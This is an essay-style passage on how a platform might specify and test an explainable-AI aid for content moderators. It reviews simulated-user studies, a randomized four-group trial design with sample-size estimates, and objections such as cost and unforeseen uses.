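The platform should first have moderators judge a few hundred old posts without help and compare their decisions with those of a panel that had plenty of time. The moderators' mistakes show how much help could improve their decisions, which Guo and colleagues' value-of-information estimates measure more formally. The platform should also count separately how often the moderators are right on posts the model gets wrong. If they already judge 60% of those posts correctly, help B only preserves their unaided accuracy, and the platform could get the same benefit by hiding the model's verdict on doubtful posts.

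Next, the designer can use simulated users to rule out weak designs before recruiting real users. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to do a participant's task. For each design, the agent learns from examples to give the right answer using the information a participant would see. Its accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the design contains.

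They compared the agents with crowd workers, 20 for each design. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. Another was to say whether the model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced some people's true ages.

| Shown with the case | Rising output: agent | Rising output: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
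| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was much better for the first task and SHAP for the second, as the agents had predicted. Tests with the agents also showed that a few examples weren't enough to reveal the faulty data, so Chen and colleagues gave people charts summarising 1,000 examples. But the agents' scores greatly overstated how well people would do, and small differences between agents weren't a reliable guide to differences between people. In the first task, for example, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

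Both tasks were about a model, but the moderator's task is not. A very capable agent that can read the whole post would gain nothing from a highlight, because it already has everything the highlight could point to. The ideal doctor gains nothing from a saliency map for the same reason. To simulate the moderator, a designer has to give the agent some of her limitations.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, simulated users with decision trees that could apply at most two tests in a row and received only rounded numbers. One version imitated people under pressure by adding up the effects of only the two most important features. The researchers compared explanations that were as faithful as possible, mentioned few features, or stayed the same for similar cases on three tasks: predicting a model's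 output, predicting how it would change, and spotting the use of a forbidden feature.

The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven held in a study with 156 people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens so that medical knowledge couldn't help them. Among the better-performing half of the participants, 13 held. None was reversed, so the simulation was a fairly safe guide to which designs were not worse than others, but it didn't reliably predict which differences would be noticeable.

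The result for the better half is weaker than it seems. Nofshin and colleagues chose that half by the same scores they were comparing, which makes the scores within each group more alike and differences between groups easier to detect. They also favoured test questions on which the simulation predicted a difference, and had only about ten people per condition. When participants worked under time pressure, none of the predicted differences held for participants as a whole. A moderator always works under time pressure, so the platform should use simulation only to discard designs that do very badly in it.

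Chen and colleagues intend their agents to inform studies with people, not replace them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also describes replacement as not yet realistic, because cognitive biases and other factors also affect people's decisions. Language models can imitate people more flexibly now than in 2022, but they still don't become tired, hurried or bored as a moderator does after 500 posts.

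### The test with real users

The final test should be an application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real task. The platform would test its own moderators on its own posts, with the usual 20 seconds. It would randomly assign the moderators to four groups: no help, the model's verdict only, the verdict with random highlights, and the verdict with the real tool. The random highlights should cover as much text as the real ones.

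| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Verdict only and no help | The benefit of the verdict |
| Random highlights and verdict only | The effect of marking any text at all |
| Real tool and random highlights | The benefit of marking the right text |
| Real tool and the model alone | Whether the moderator improves on the model |

The platform needs the random highlights to tell better judgement from greater compliance. Without the last comparison, it could call help A a success, even though help A might well raise moderators' accuracy and still leave them less accurate than the model. Asking moderators to predict the model's verdicts or rate the tool's clarity wouldn't answer any of these questions, because such proxy tasks and ratings can favour the wrong design.

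The platform should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong verdicts. These separate figures can also be easier to measure than overall accuracy. In the illustrative figures, moderators correct 20% of wrong verdicts with help A and 60% with help B. By a standard calculation, a test would need about 20 wrong verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the model's usual error rate, that takes about 130 posts, so the platform could learn quickly that B is better than A. Showing that moderators with help B are half a percentage point more accurate than the model alone would take around 55,000 decisions, so the platform might never be sure that B is better than having no moderator. Both estimates assume that decisions are independent, so a test in which each moderator judges many posts would need more.

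The test should also keep the model's usual error rate, because moderators who notice extra mistakes will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Objections to a narrow specification

All this takes time and money, though writing the requirements takes little of either. In the study by Obaidi and colleagues, six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write one by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. But the researchers had given them the users' needs in advance, and most of the expense is in finding those needs and testing the result. Suppose the whole process takes 200 hours of moderators' time and the finished assistive tool saves 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, as the labeled phrases did at Snapchat. It would take about 545,000 posts to recover the time, a number that a large platform could easily reach but a small forum never would.

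Building help without a specification also has drawbacks. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites a review by Chazette and colleagues, which found that explanations can make a system easier to understand but may harm its performance and security and make it more expensive to develop. A specification can save money by showing a team that users don't need an explanation it was about to build. The early steps also let a team stop before the expensive ones if, for example, moderators make few mistakes without help.

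Users may not use the tool as its designers intended. Physicians in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues used the same cues for different purposes: to interpret measurements, to assess the patient's overall condition, and to form or evaluate a treatment plan. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the AI's own task can miss ways clinicians use a tool successfully. Similarly, the moderator might use the marked phrases mainly to write the notice that tells someone why she removed a post, and a test that counted only correct removals would miss any improvement in those notices.

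This is a good reason to watch how people use a tool after its release, and to write a second specification when a new use matters. It is a weaker reason to drop the original measure. If a team can count any benefit it happens to find as success, almost no tool will fail. Notices can have their own measure, such as how many people appeal successfully, and the marked phrases may help with notices without helping at all with decisions.

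A narrow tool can also miss needs that nobody foresaw. When people invent a new coded insult, the tool won't mark it, and a moderator used to the marks may read the rest of the post less carefully. The platform can reduce this risk by keeping the full post and conversation in view, letting moderators report phrases the tool missed, and regularly having them judge a random sample of posts without the tool. The sample would also show whether the model had become so accurate that the moderator's review was no longer useful. Even with these steps, a new insult may go unnoticed for a while, because the moderators may not recognise it either.

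Perhaps the most serious objection is that a general assistant can already do much of this. A moderator can ask a language model what a phrase means, whether a quotation counts as an exception, or how to word a notice, without anyone specifying each use in advance. A general assistant is probably the better choice for rare, varied or low-stakes questions, because a team could spend months building a tool that answers only one of them.

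But the platform can specify a use without building a separate product for it. It could give the general assistant the moderator's specification as instructions and test its answers as it would any other tool's. An assistant that passes the test for removal decisions may still write bad notices, so writing notices would need its own test. The platform would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, because a new model will make different mistakes and moderators may be worse at catching them.
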